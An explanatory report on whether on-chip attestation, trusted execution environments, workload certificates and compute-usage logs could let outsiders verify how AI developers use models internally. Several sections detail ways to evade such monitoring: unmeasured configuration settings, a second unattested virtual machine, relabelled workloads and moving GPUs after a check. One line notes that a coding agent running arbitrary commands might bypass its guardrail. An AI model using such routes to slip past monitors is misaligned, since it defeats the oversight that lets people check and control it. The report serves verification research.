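# Whether hardware-enabled mechanisms could make internal AI use verifiable

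## Internal AI use and what a proof about it must show

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions built into AI chips, or attached to them, that produce evidence about what the chips are doing or restrict what they can do. Internal AI use means running AI models inside the company that develops them, for research, coding, evaluation or other work, as opposed to serving customers. Developers use their strongest models internally before customers get them, and sometimes never release them. Outsiders learn about this use mostly from the developers' own reports. Hardware might supply evidence that does not rest on the developer's word. How much it could supply depends on how these companies use AI internally and what a proof about that use would need to show.

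### What developers do with their own models

Much internal use is coding. An agent, a model that works through a long task by itself, calling tools and running programs, writes changes to the company's software and tests them. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that by mid-2026 Claude was writing most of the new code at Anthropic, which develops Claude.

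Research agents do more than write code. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) divide AI research and development (R&D) into generating ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, and expect AI to take over parts of every stage. An experiment often involves training a small model to see whether an idea works, so a research agent needs some chips to run on and others for the experiments it launches. Evaluations, the tests a developer runs to learn what a model can do and how it behaves, also need chips.

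The model that employees use can differ a lot from the one customers get. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that companies often keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for research. Internal systems may also have permissions that no customer's chatbot has, such as reading the company's private code, launching training runs or calling on other AI systems. Internal use also has no clear starting point, because a model can gradually go from being the subject of an experiment to being a tool that everyone relies on, while its developers keep changing it.

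Some unreleased models are stronger than any on sale, and leaving them out gives a misleading view of how fast AI is advancing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that capability jumped once and the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. That argument fails when the unreleased models are included.

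### Why pace and autonomy became a matter for outside limits

The worry is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build still better ones. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for slowing capability gains so that work on the risks could keep up (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer.

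An outside measurement followed two months later. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside look at internal use so far. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Both numbers are uncertain. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

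METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. If that is right, an outsider who only counted a company's chips or added up the operations in its training runs would miss most of what changed, and would need to know what the company was using the chips for.

Autonomy raises a separate problem. Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the research process needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap, because agents leave logs that human researchers do not and people have more time to check things. It could also widen the gap, because agents produce more code and decisions than people can review, and researchers who stop doing hands-on work may lose the knowledge they need to spot errors. The paper treats the net effect as an open empirical question, which seems fair.

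Proposals for limits now come in several forms. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that includes a speed limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, according to the list of its principles in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, a paper from the think tank IFP, proposes naming the automated research activities that could pose severe risks, setting thresholds, and giving companies that cross one incentives to move compute and staff towards serving users or safety research. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later stages of training. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for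 pacing the frontier*, but also listed drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

All of these depend on facts from inside the company. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reprinted a statement in his newsletter conceding that the technical and governance tools for pacing frontier AI development as a whole do not yet exist. Verification is one of the missing tools. Every company is under pressure not to slow down alone, and rivals have little reason to rely on a promise to slow down that they cannot check.

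### What outsiders can see today

Public benchmarks do not help much here because they measure what a model can do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that they cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. Measuring that requires evidence from inside AI companies.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, covers how much of the company's AI R&D is done by AI, how well people can oversee and interrupt its agents, and how it divides its compute. The estimate of AI's part in research is a snapshot from August. For the week of 13 to 20 July, the company estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI R&D compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic discussed uses for such figures, including reserving compute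 for safety and limiting the share available to AI research agents.

Anthropic's self-reported figure of 6% for the share of its R&D compute that went to safety covers one week, and Anthropic decided which jobs counted as safety. The figure doesn't show how much of the company's total compute went to safety, and a developer could raise the percentage without doing more safety work by relabelling some of its other research as customer service. These limits don't suggest that the figure is wrong, but an outsider cannot check it. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, and a 2026 proposal called Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures (VCAD) would have auditors check regular reports of this kind. Anthropic says it included compute in its metrics because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details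 practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

METR's assessment shows what an outsider can learn through privileged access, and the limits of that access. Its staff saw internal performance data for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. They did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or to the unreleased models. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to remove confidential information that could help competitors. Readers can therefore see METR's conclusions but must take much of the supporting evidence on trust.

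Even with good access, reviewers can disagree with a company about what the evidence means. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Better measurement could establish which models ran, when, and on how many chips, but it will not settle every such dispute.

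Kwon and Casper examined the European Union's AI Act and its code of practice, two state laws (California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act) and a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, as they stood in January 2026. They found three kinds of gaps: unclear scope, assessments that cannot keep up with constantly changing systems, and regulators who know only what companies choose to disclose.

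The federal bill bans the deployment of non-compliant systems but defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so the ban does not cover models used only inside the company. The two state laws do address internal use. Both require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines "extensively", which could be measured by days of use, number of staff, chip-hours or reliance on the model's output. The EU act covers systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", which Kwon and Casper read as including most internal use. The act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, though Kwon and Casper argue that speeding up commercial model development should not qualify.

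On timing, they imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes daily throughout February, adding new tools and connections. By March it may be a substantially different system. Yet the company does not have to report the change if it judged each step immaterial by its own criteria. The next quarterly summary will still be due, but it will give only an overview.

The information gap is the most relevant to verification. California and New York require developers to submit confidential quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use, but not the underlying data, and neither law provides a way to check the summaries. Under the EU code, the detailed report on a model is due when the developer places the model on the market; for a purely internal model, regulators mainly get a high-level description of the company's safety processes. The federal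 bill would let officials demand code, training data and model weights, but they would first have to know which developers to ask. Kwon and Casper call this circular, because a regulator needs jurisdiction to compel disclosure of the facts that would establish its jurisdiction. Incident reports and whistleblowers help after something has gone wrong, but they give regulators little information about routine use.

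### Provers, verifiers and commitments

In research on verification, the *prover* runs the chips and makes claims about them, and the *verifier* checks those claims. The verifier could be a regulator, an auditor, a rival company or another government. With internal use, the prover is the AI developer, which also controls the building, the network and the staff, and often knows the machines better than any inspector.

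The claims concern *workloads*, which are individual jobs run on AI chips. Most workloads are either *training*, which changes a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour, also called its weights), or *inference*, which runs a finished model to produce outputs. Running a coding agent is inference. Large jobs run on clusters, which are groups of chips with fast links that let them act as one machine. A frontier developer's clusters may hold many thousands of chips. Usage is usually measured in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is the use of one chip for one hour.

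The prover will not want to hand over its records, which contain trade secrets, and the verifier will not want to wait for records that the prover could rewrite in the meantime. A *hash* gets around part of this. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, a change of one character gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file that matches. Suppose a developer hashes its job log every midnight and sends the verifier only the hash. Three months later the verifier asks for the log of one particular day, hashes what it receives and compares. If the strings match, this is the log that existed that night. The hash acts as a *commitment*: it fixes a record now without revealing it. (In practice the developer would mix in a random number first, so that nobody could identify a short record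 by hashing guesses.)

A commitment does not show whether the log was true when the developer wrote it, or whether there was a second log for another set of machines. Hardware-enabled mechanisms are meant to address both questions by having the chip, or a device next to it, produce the record instead of the company's own software.

Researchers first developed these mechanisms for other purposes, and the proposals of 2023 and 2024 mostly concerned export controls and limits on training. The United States restricts sales of high-end AI chips to a number of countries, and a chip that could report its location, or what a buyer was doing with it, would make such controls easier to enforce. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) still makes a version of this argument: if sellers could verify how exported chips were used, governments might not need to ban sales to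 whole countries. For training limits, chips would record enough about a large run for an inspector to compare it with a permitted size. Both purposes involve looking for very large training runs or for chips that are somewhere, or used in some way, they shouldn't be. Internal use offers neither sign, because the chips are where they should be and their owner has every right to run them, so a verifier would need to know what the chips are doing from one hour to the next.

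### Accuracy, rule-compliance and completeness

Baker and colleagues break verification into subgoals, which for a claim about internal use reduce to three things a proof must establish.

*Accuracy* means that the prover's declarations are true. If the log lists model A as running on 4,000 chips for six hours, then that model must have run on that many chips for that long. Baker and colleagues describe this as checking that models and their outputs "were generated as claimed".

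*Rule-compliance* means that the declared work obeys the rule, once the verifier believes the declaration. Checking this sometimes takes only arithmetic, but often it requires judging what a workload was for or testing the model involved. Even when a developer complies with a technical rule, the rule may not serve its purpose. For example, a developer could prove that it kept research under some share of its compute while better agents let its researchers get twice as much out of every chip-hour.

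*Completeness* means that the declared workloads leave no significant amount of computing power unaccounted for. The verifier must account for the use of every chip it knows about. It must also have reason to think there are no others, because even a perfectly accurate log of compliant work proves very little if chips in another building are not logged.

A developer can fail any one of these requirements while meeting the other two. It can declare all of its internal use but mislabel some of it, declare all of it truthfully but exceed the limit, or declare only the use that complies.

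### Four claims to test

What the three requirements demand in practice varies with the claim. Four examples cover most of what people have wanted to limit or require, and they make quite different demands on a mechanism:

- Capabilities research, meaning work that makes models more capable, stays below a set share of the developer's compute.
- Nobody uses a new model internally before a set date.
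- Only approved models run.
- Monitoring of the company's AI agents is switched on.

The share claim leaves the most room for error, because it is about a total. Let *r* be the share of all available chip-hours that the developer declares as capabilities research, *u* the share that the verifier cannot account for, and *c* the cap. All the unaccounted time could have gone to research too, so the claim is certain to hold only if *r* + *u* < *c*. If a developer with 100,000 chips (16.8 million chip-hours a week) and a cap of 40% declares 37.5%, the verifier can tolerate an unexplained share of just under 2.5%, equivalent to just under 2,500 chips running all week. Determining *r* is harder, because someone has to decide which jobs are capabilities research. An agent fixing bugs in training software might count, and so might a safety experiment that happens to teach the company how to train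 better models. Any research mislabelled as other work uses up the same margin as unaccounted chip-hours.

The date claim leaves hardly any margin, because it is a claim that something did not happen, and even a small amount of use would make it false. Fifty chips could plausibly let a team of researchers work with a new model. That is 0.05% of the same fleet, and a fiftieth of the leak that the share claim could tolerate. Baker and colleagues studied only uses of thousands of chips over multiple months, so a violation this small falls well outside their scope. Compliance is also hard to define, because the developer has to run the model before the date to evaluate it, and evaluation is inference, like any other use. The rule therefore needs an exemption for testing, and the verifier needs some way to distinguish a test of the model's coding ability from ordinary coding work. The rule also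 needs a definition of "the new model" that covers a version saved a week earlier in training, or a smaller model trained to imitate it.

Identifying models is easier for the approved-models claim. The verifier can keep a list of hashes of approved weights and treat any weights that do not match as a violation, so it does not have to recognise a disguised copy of a particular model. But every research experiment produces new weights that are not on the list, as does every round of fine-tuning of the kind that Kwon and Casper describe. Applying the rule to every chip would therefore stop research. A workable version would probably cover only the models that act as agents on company systems, and the verifier would then have to establish which workloads those are. The proof must be as complete as for the date claim, because a single unlisted model on a few chips breaks the rule.

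The monitoring claim concerns the software around a model more than the model itself. Accuracy means that the monitoring program the developer declared was the one running, and that nobody had altered it or loosened its thresholds. Completeness means that every agent's actions passed through it, including those of agents started by other agents. Chip-hours are nearly useless for checking this, because an unmonitored agent can use as much compute as a monitored one. The monitor may not even run on AI chips, because a program that records commands or blocks network connections can run on an ordinary processor, out of reach of any mechanism in the accelerator next to it. Rule-compliance depends on what the rule requires. Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, and a monitor whose alerts nobody reads provides neither.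 Hardware might be able to prove that the program was loaded, but a verifier would have to learn from people whether anyone acted on its alerts.

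## On-chip attestation: certifying what software a chip runs

Attestation lets a chip sign a statement about the software loaded on it. Someone far away can then check that statement without relying on the chip's owner. Cloud customers use attestation to check rented machines they cannot inspect. With internal use, the developer usually writes the software too, so only the outside verifier needs convincing.

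### How a chip attests to its software

Attestation starts at the factory, where the manufacturer burns a secret into each chip. The chip derives its private signing key from this secret, which software on the machine cannot read. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), AMD's server processors also include their firmware's version numbers in the derivation, so the key depends on which version is installed.

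When the machine starts, a small program in read-only memory loads the firmware, the firmware loads a bootloader, the bootloader loads the core of the operating system (the kernel), and the kernel starts the applications. In a *measured boot*, each stage hashes the next one before handing over control, and the hash goes into a protected register. Software cannot overwrite the register. It can only extend it, by a rule of this kind:

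new value = H(old value ‖ H(next stage))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so changing one byte of any stage, or the order in which the stages load, changes the final value. This final value is the software's *measurement*.

The verifier sends the machine a *nonce*, a random number used only once. The chip puts the nonce, the measurement and its firmware versions into a report and signs it. The nonce prevents the operator from reusing an old report. The verifier checks the signature against the chip's certificate, then follows a chain of certificates up to the manufacturer's. Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that without the certificates, the verifier would know only that some key had signed the measurement. Finally, the verifier compares the measurement with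 the expected value, which it can calculate by building the same software from source code.

A related feature, *secure boot*, makes the chip refuse to load software that lacks an approved signature. Ruiloba Portilla (2025) notes in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* that secure boot needs only a public key on the chip, whereas attestation needs a private key that must stay secret, because anyone who extracts it can forge reports. Because advanced AI chips already have versions of both features, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, think some mechanisms may need only new firmware or drivers.

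A measurement would be of little use if the operator could alter the software in memory after it was taken. Chips therefore combine attestation with a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), an isolated, encrypted region whose contents the operator should be unable to read or change. On servers this is usually a *confidential virtual machine*. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, and a program called the hypervisor runs several of them on one server. Normally the hypervisor can read all their memory, but the processor encrypts a confidential machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives. Cloud customers want this mainly for privacy. A developer doesn't need to hide its model from itself, so the important protection for internal use is that the operator can't tamper with the program from outside after it has started.

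### From the processor to its GPUs

AI models run mostly on GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common AI chips), which have their own memory and firmware that the processor's measurement does not cover. Nvidia introduced a confidential computing mode with its Hopper generation of GPUs, which includes the H100. The mode works only with a processor that supports confidential virtual machines. Nvidia publishes few details, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how the mode works from patents, driver code and experiments on an H100.

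Each GPU has its own fused key and a chain of five certificates ending at Nvidia. A program inside the virtual machine checks the chain, queries an Nvidia service for revoked certificates, and then requests the GPU's signed report. The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration. The program compares the hashes with reference values that Nvidia publishes for that driver and firmware version. The virtual machine and the GPU also establish keys to encrypt the data passing between them, because the operator could otherwise read or alter it. A remote verifier checks the processor's report on the virtual machine together with the GPU's report, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes for a newer GPU generation.

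The GPU's report covers its firmware and settings but not which AI model it is running. That information has to come from the software in the virtual machine, which loads the weights onto the GPU, so any claim about the model depends on what that software does.

Frontier models also need many GPUs at once, but Hopper's first software releases allowed only one confidential GPU per virtual machine. A later mode gave a single virtual machine several GPUs but left the traffic on NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, unencrypted. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts it. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) tested a Blackwell server with eight B300 GPUs, which the operator can divide into confidential groups of one, two, four or eight. They ran computations on a group of two and started groups of four, but a bug in the operator's software stopped them from running a workload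 on all eight. They also found that the virtual machine can check each GPU, but not the program that sets up the links between GPUs or the routing tables that determine where the traffic goes. The operator controls both, which matters more when the operator is the party being checked.

Nvidia's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protected area to a whole rack. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single security domain covering 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them. Nvidia lists the platform's chips as in full production. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs would still fill about 139 of these racks, so a verifier would need reports from all of them and a way to tell which racks were working on the same job.

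The protection slows the chip somewhat. Nvidia advertises up to 98% of unprotected performance. Yin and Wang found that arithmetic on a B300 hardly slowed down, but serving a language model lost 13–27% of its throughput because data moved much more slowly between the virtual machine and the GPU. Changing one scheduling option recovered more than half of the loss in their main test. Their figures come mostly from single runs, though they saw the slower data transfer on three kinds of GPU.

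### What an auditor could borrow from private AI services

Several companies already run AI services that rely on attestation. Gloria Z discusses designs from Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil, all of which aim to prove to users that the company cannot read their data. In each design, the user's software verifies the TEE before sending anything.

In WhatsApp's version, which summarises messages among other things, the phone sends a nonce when it opens a connection. Software inside the virtual machine creates a new pair of encryption keys, and the processor signs a report that includes hashes of the public key and of a bundle listing everything loaded on the machine. The phone checks the report against AMD's root key, which is built into the app, and rejects firmware below a minimum version. It also checks that each item in the bundle has an entry in an outside log, currently run by Cloudflare.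 If these checks pass, the phone encrypts its request with the public key, so that only that virtual machine can read it.

Meta makes the program files in this log available to eligible researchers. It keeps the models and their standing instructions private and puts only their hashes in the log. An auditor could check internal models the same way, without a copy of the weights. Gloria Z notes that a third party can run the same check as a user, and that a company could let an auditor request attestations from all its deployments. Besides protecting privacy, the attested software could, for example, pass every input through a safety filter, or record the computing resources each run used and add a summary to a tamper-evident log.

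Gloria Z also hopes that commercial demand will pay for much of the engineering. That is plausible for services with customers, but less so for internal use. If a phone running WhatsApp receives a bad report, it sends no messages, so Meta has an immediate reason to keep the reports valid. A developer's own staff would keep using an internal agent even if it could not attest to anything, unless a regulator or a contract required the report before the agent could run.

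### Workload certificates

Attesting to a complete software image works for a service that runs the same program for weeks, but a research cluster runs many different jobs, and no auditor could review an image for each one. Baker and colleagues therefore propose a fixed layer of system software, which secure boot would keep on every chip. This layer would examine each job the developer loads and sign a *workload certificate* for it.

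The developer would attach a declaration to each job, stating whether the job is training or inference and which memory locations or data packets will hold the model weights, the training data and the users' inputs. The developer wouldn't need to declare the code, which has to be loaded anyway. The system software would check the declaration before the chip signed a certificate. One certificate might then show that a particular model produced given outputs from given inputs, and another might show that specified code and data produced a particular model.

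Checking the declaration is the hard part. A developer could place an approved model in the declared location but run the job with different weights disguised as input data. A developer could also hide the finished weights from a training job in harmless-looking output, or generate the training data inside the cluster so that nobody sees it arrive. The system software would have to look for behaviour that doesn't fit the declaration. During training, for instance, chips repeatedly combine their results in a recognisable pattern, and the weights are the main thing to leave the cluster at the end. Baker and colleagues list this problem as unsolved, and their other safeguards are of limited use until it is solved.

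The system software could run these checks itself, or sign a log for the verifier to test later. The verifier could also run private tests inside a TEE that releases only a pass or fail result, so neither side sees the other's secrets. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, using confidential computing for safety evaluations.

A developer might also withhold a certificate that showed a violation. To expose this, a counter in secure storage on the chip could record how many certificates the chip has issued. If the counter reads 412 and the developer hands over 409 certificates, three are missing. Alternatively, the chip could slow down unless it regularly receives confirmation that its certificates have arrived. A developer could also mix in chips that lack the system software. The compliant chips could then require certificates from their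 neighbours before exchanging data, or list the identity of every chip in the cluster.

Baker and colleagues report that a limited version of workload certificates already exists as open-source software. The complete version needs secure boot that the owner cannot switch off without leaving a trace, but hardware often includes an option to disable it. Ruiloba Portilla rates records that servers attest to directly as very strong evidence, but expensive and not always practical at scale. Even a perfect certificate would not show whether use was internal, because "inference" covers both a customer's question and an in-house agent's research, and the declaration has no field to distinguish them.

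### An example: a monitored coding agent

Suppose a developer tells an auditor that its internal coding agent runs an approved model, and that a monitoring program checks every command before the agent carries it out. This combines two claims from the previous section.

The developer builds a virtual machine image containing the kernel, the GPU driver, the monitor, the program that runs the model, and the program that turns the model's output into commands. The image also includes a small start-up program that contains the hash of the approved weights. At launch, this program checks the GPUs' reports, hashes the weights file, and shuts the machine down if anything doesn't match. The auditor reads the source code, builds the same image, and calculates the measurement the image should produce. At a time it chooses, the auditor sends a nonce and receives the reports from the processor and the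 GPUs.

If everything matches, the auditor knows that a genuine processor loaded exactly this image and that the attached GPUs are genuine and in confidential mode. The auditor can also conclude that the machine loaded the approved weights, because the start-up program accepts no others, and that commands pass through the monitor, because the code gives them no other route. However, the hardware certifies only the identity of the code, so the conclusions about weights and monitoring hold only if the auditor understood that code correctly.

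Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built something close to the monitoring half in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. They put an open-source guardrail, a program that screens an agent's inputs and responses, into a TEE on Amazon's cloud, with a wrapper that every message had to pass through. They then loaded the agent, which could stay private. For each response, the TEE could sign the measurement of the wrapper and guardrail along with a hash of the input and response, which ties the proof to that response. In simulated attacks, the check detected all 10 attempts to modify the guardrail's code, all 100 altered attestations and all 100 altered responses. Running inside the TEE made each step take 25–38% longer.

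The prototype did not verify that the agent used an approved model. The agent's language model ran on an outside service, as did the model behind the content filter, so the TEE could attest only to the code that called them. A developer with its own GPUs could bring both models inside the protected area, but it would have to run all of those GPUs in confidential mode.

### Where the proof stops

The measurement covers only what the designers put into it. If the monitor reads its alert threshold from a file that the operator supplies after the measurement, the developer can set the threshold so high that no command triggers an alert, and the auditor would still receive a valid report.

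WhatsApp's system had several weaknesses of this sort before its launch. A review by the security firm Trail of Bits, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), took 12 weeks of work and found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the most instructive ones. The system took its measurement before loading environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start. A malicious insider could have used one of them to make the system load extra code, for example to copy every message to another server. The measurement also left out the tables that tell an operating system what hardware is present, so the operator could have supplied false tables to invent a device with access to protected memory. In both cases the attestation would still have passed.

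Two other flaws were in the check itself. The phone relied on the security patch version reported by the firmware instead of reading it from AMD's certificate, and the reports contained no nonce. An attacker who broke into a single TEE once could have kept its report and keys and used them indefinitely to pass off a fake server as a real one. Meta fixed all four of these flaws. It resolved 16 issues in total before launch and partly resolved four more, leaving eight that the reviewers considered minor or informational.

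Trail of Bits regards these as implementation mistakes, not defects in the idea of a TEE. That seems right, but it is less reassuring for internal use, because a developer trying to get around a limit would want an auditor to miss the kind of flaw that Meta wanted its reviewers to find. The developer would need only one unmeasured setting among thousands to get around the limit.

The measurement describes the machine's state at launch, so an attacker who later takes over the running kernel can replace programs or alter settings without changing the measurement. Coding agents make this more likely than most software does, because they routinely run commands. Jin and colleagues warn that an agent able to run arbitrary commands inside the TEE might bypass the guardrail, and suggest loading only prompts, and nothing executable, after the measurement. A coding agent cannot work under that restriction,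 so the developer would have to run the agent's commands in a separate machine, with the monitor between that machine and the agent. Regular restarts from a clean image, which Meta uses, would also limit how long a change could last.

Correctly attested code can also work badly. In Jin and colleagues' test, the content filter recognised only 54% of the unsafe examples, and the signed proofs were just as valid for the ones it missed. Because the filter is public, a dishonest operator can also keep testing content against it until something harmful gets through. An auditor should therefore treat a valid proof as evidence that the filter ran, and test separately how much it catches.

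Someone also has to review the code, and developers will not want to publish it. Ruiloba Portilla lists three options: an independent auditor inspects the code and signs its hash, several of the company's own reviewers sign it, or trusted software, possibly an AI agent, reviews it inside a TEE. Whoever does this must also confirm that the reviewed source produces the binary that the chip measured. This requires every build of the source to be identical byte for byte. Trail of Bits reports that Meta has made progress on this but has not fully achieved it.

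### A second virtual machine on the same hardware

Even if the auditor solved all of these problems, the report would still cover only one virtual machine. The developer controls the hypervisor, so it can start a second virtual machine with a different model and no monitor. The first machine cannot detect the second, because isolation hides each from the other. When Yin and Wang ran two confidential machines side by side on one server, each could access only its own two GPUs. The second machine doesn't have to be confidential, since nobody will ask it for a report. Employees could send routine work to the attested agent and everything else to the unmonitored one.

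Gloria Z calls this the gaping hole in the plan and gives a rough estimate of its size. If 1% of the capacity escapes the attestations in a data centre of 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, those 100 GPUs can together perform 10¹⁷ operations a second. In about 116 days they would reach 10²⁴ operations, the stricter training threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Real jobs use only part of a chip's peak speed, so at 40% utilisation the same run would take about 290 days. Using a finished model internally requires far less computation, and half of those GPUs could be enough for a team to start using a new model early.

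One remedy is to require a report from every GPU, but this would only verify their use at the moment of the check. Each GPU has a unique certificate, so an auditor with a full list could check that all of them were attached to approved virtual machines at the same time. However, Gu and colleagues assume that an operator can move a GPU from one virtual machine to another, so a developer could have every GPU in place for the check and move some of them a minute later.

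Randomly timed queries that demand a fast reply, which Baker and colleagues suggest, would make this harder. On Yin and Wang's server, activating a group of GPUs for a virtual machine took 10 to 20 seconds, and loading a 120-billion-parameter model took at least another eight. If the auditor demanded an answer within five seconds, a GPU that was busy elsewhere probably could not get back in time. However, this works only if every chip is supposed to be running attested software all the time. On a developer's research cluster, some GPUs are idle, some are broken, and many run experiments that no auditor has approved, and the developer can use any of these to explain why a GPU did not answer. The auditor would then need an hour-by-hour record of what each missing chip was doing.

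## Usage logs and on-chip metering: accounting for every chip-hour

A developer already has much of the hour-by-hour record of how its chips are used. On a large cluster, a program called a scheduler decides which job runs on which machines, and normally records who started the job, when, and on how many chips. To turn these records into evidence, the developer would have to record more about each job, add up the computing done by all the jobs, and let an outsider compare the total with what the chips could have done, a process called *compute accounting*. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group known for its AI forecasts, published a detailed plan for it under the name Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures (VCAD).

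### What the log would contain

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want each developer to keep a database of all the compute it uses, measured in GPU-hours. One made-up entry in their illustration is a research job belonging to a user called mchen, which spent 96,000 hours of Nvidia GB200 time running a file called train.py on a dataset called web-mix-v9. Every entry gives the type of chip and the time window. The other fields depend on the kind of work:

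| Workload | User | What ran | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D | Owner of the job | Code and datasets | Jobs and agents it started; the agent that started it |
| External inference | Customer's key or login | Model, tokens, transcript | Whether the output feeds into training |
| Internal inference | Key | Model, tokens, transcript | Whether the output feeds into training; R&D jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner of the job | Model, tokens, transcript | Workloads it monitors |

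A token is a word or part of a word, and a key is the code a program uses to identify itself when it calls a model. The log omits the transcript if the developer has agreed not to retain the data.

The table separates internal from external inference, which the workload certificates of the previous section could not do. An auditor could also use the links to find every experiment an internal coding agent launched, or to look for agents that no monitoring entry points to. However, R&D entries have no field for the model, so if a research job loads an unreleased model to help with an experiment, the auditor would have to discover this from the code. This gap matters for a rule that nobody may use a new model before a set date.

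### From log entries to percentages

The example database includes Google's TPU v7, Amazon's Trainium2 and two generations of Nvidia chips. An hour on one chip can provide as much computing as several hours on another, so VCAD converts all usage into a common unit, such as H100-hours.

The conversion rate can change the result considerably. Suppose a developer does its research on 10,000 new chips and serves customers on 10,000 H100s. If one new chip counts as two H100s, research takes 67% of the compute, and if it counts as three, research takes 75%. There may be no single correct rate, because a new chip's advantage over an older one depends on the calculation. In a reply on the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov notes that Nvidia's Rubin chips run 4.4 times faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones, compared with the usual factor of two on older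 chips. A developer that could choose the rate after seeing the totals could easily adjust its research share. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their rates so that outsiders can at least redo the calculation.

AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also helps safety, and admit that the category is hard to define precisely.

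The company also has to estimate its idle compute, meaning chips that are off or unused. Some are spares in case others fail, some are down for repair, and some sit in new racks that are not yet in use. This category deserves suspicion because an idle chip and a chip running an unlogged job look identical in a software log.

In Dean and Larsen's example, capabilities research takes 64% of the compute and serving customers takes 19%. Classifiers that screen for misuse take 4%, other research takes 4%, and 7% is idle. The remaining 2% is customer traffic that later feeds into training. Under the proposal, this also counts towards capabilities, bringing that total to 66%. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any particular company.

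The company would publish such a breakdown regularly, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, unresolved discrepancies and an estimated error rate. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects that it had classed as non-capabilities work, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of that work's compute had really gone to capabilities research, the sample would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰), though someone would still have to recognise it from the description.

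A third-party auditor would then check the disclosure. Dean and Larsen suggest including it first in the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, and later in a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures. They expect the liability to encourage honesty even before an audit, since a chief executive who could be punished for a false figure would want the company's own staff to check it first.

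### Cheating the log, and an error of 6%

Dean and Larsen do not think this basic version could verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong motive to cheat. Their diagram shows seven attacks, five between the chips and the database, where the developer's software creates the entries, and two between the database and the published figures. Those two are doing the research on someone else's compute and labelling capabilities research as something else. Dean and Larsen worry about both because a company could drift into either without anyone deliberately lying.

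Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that an auditor has to check both accuracy and completeness for nearly every limit on AI research, including limits that do not mention compute. For example, to verify that a company delays internal use of a new model, an auditor would also have to rule out staff doing AI research with the company's public service or another company's models and bringing the results back in. A rule that agents must have monitors also requires both checks, because a developer could run agents without monitors on hidden chips.

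Lifland has only medium confidence in these arguments, but the central one seems right.

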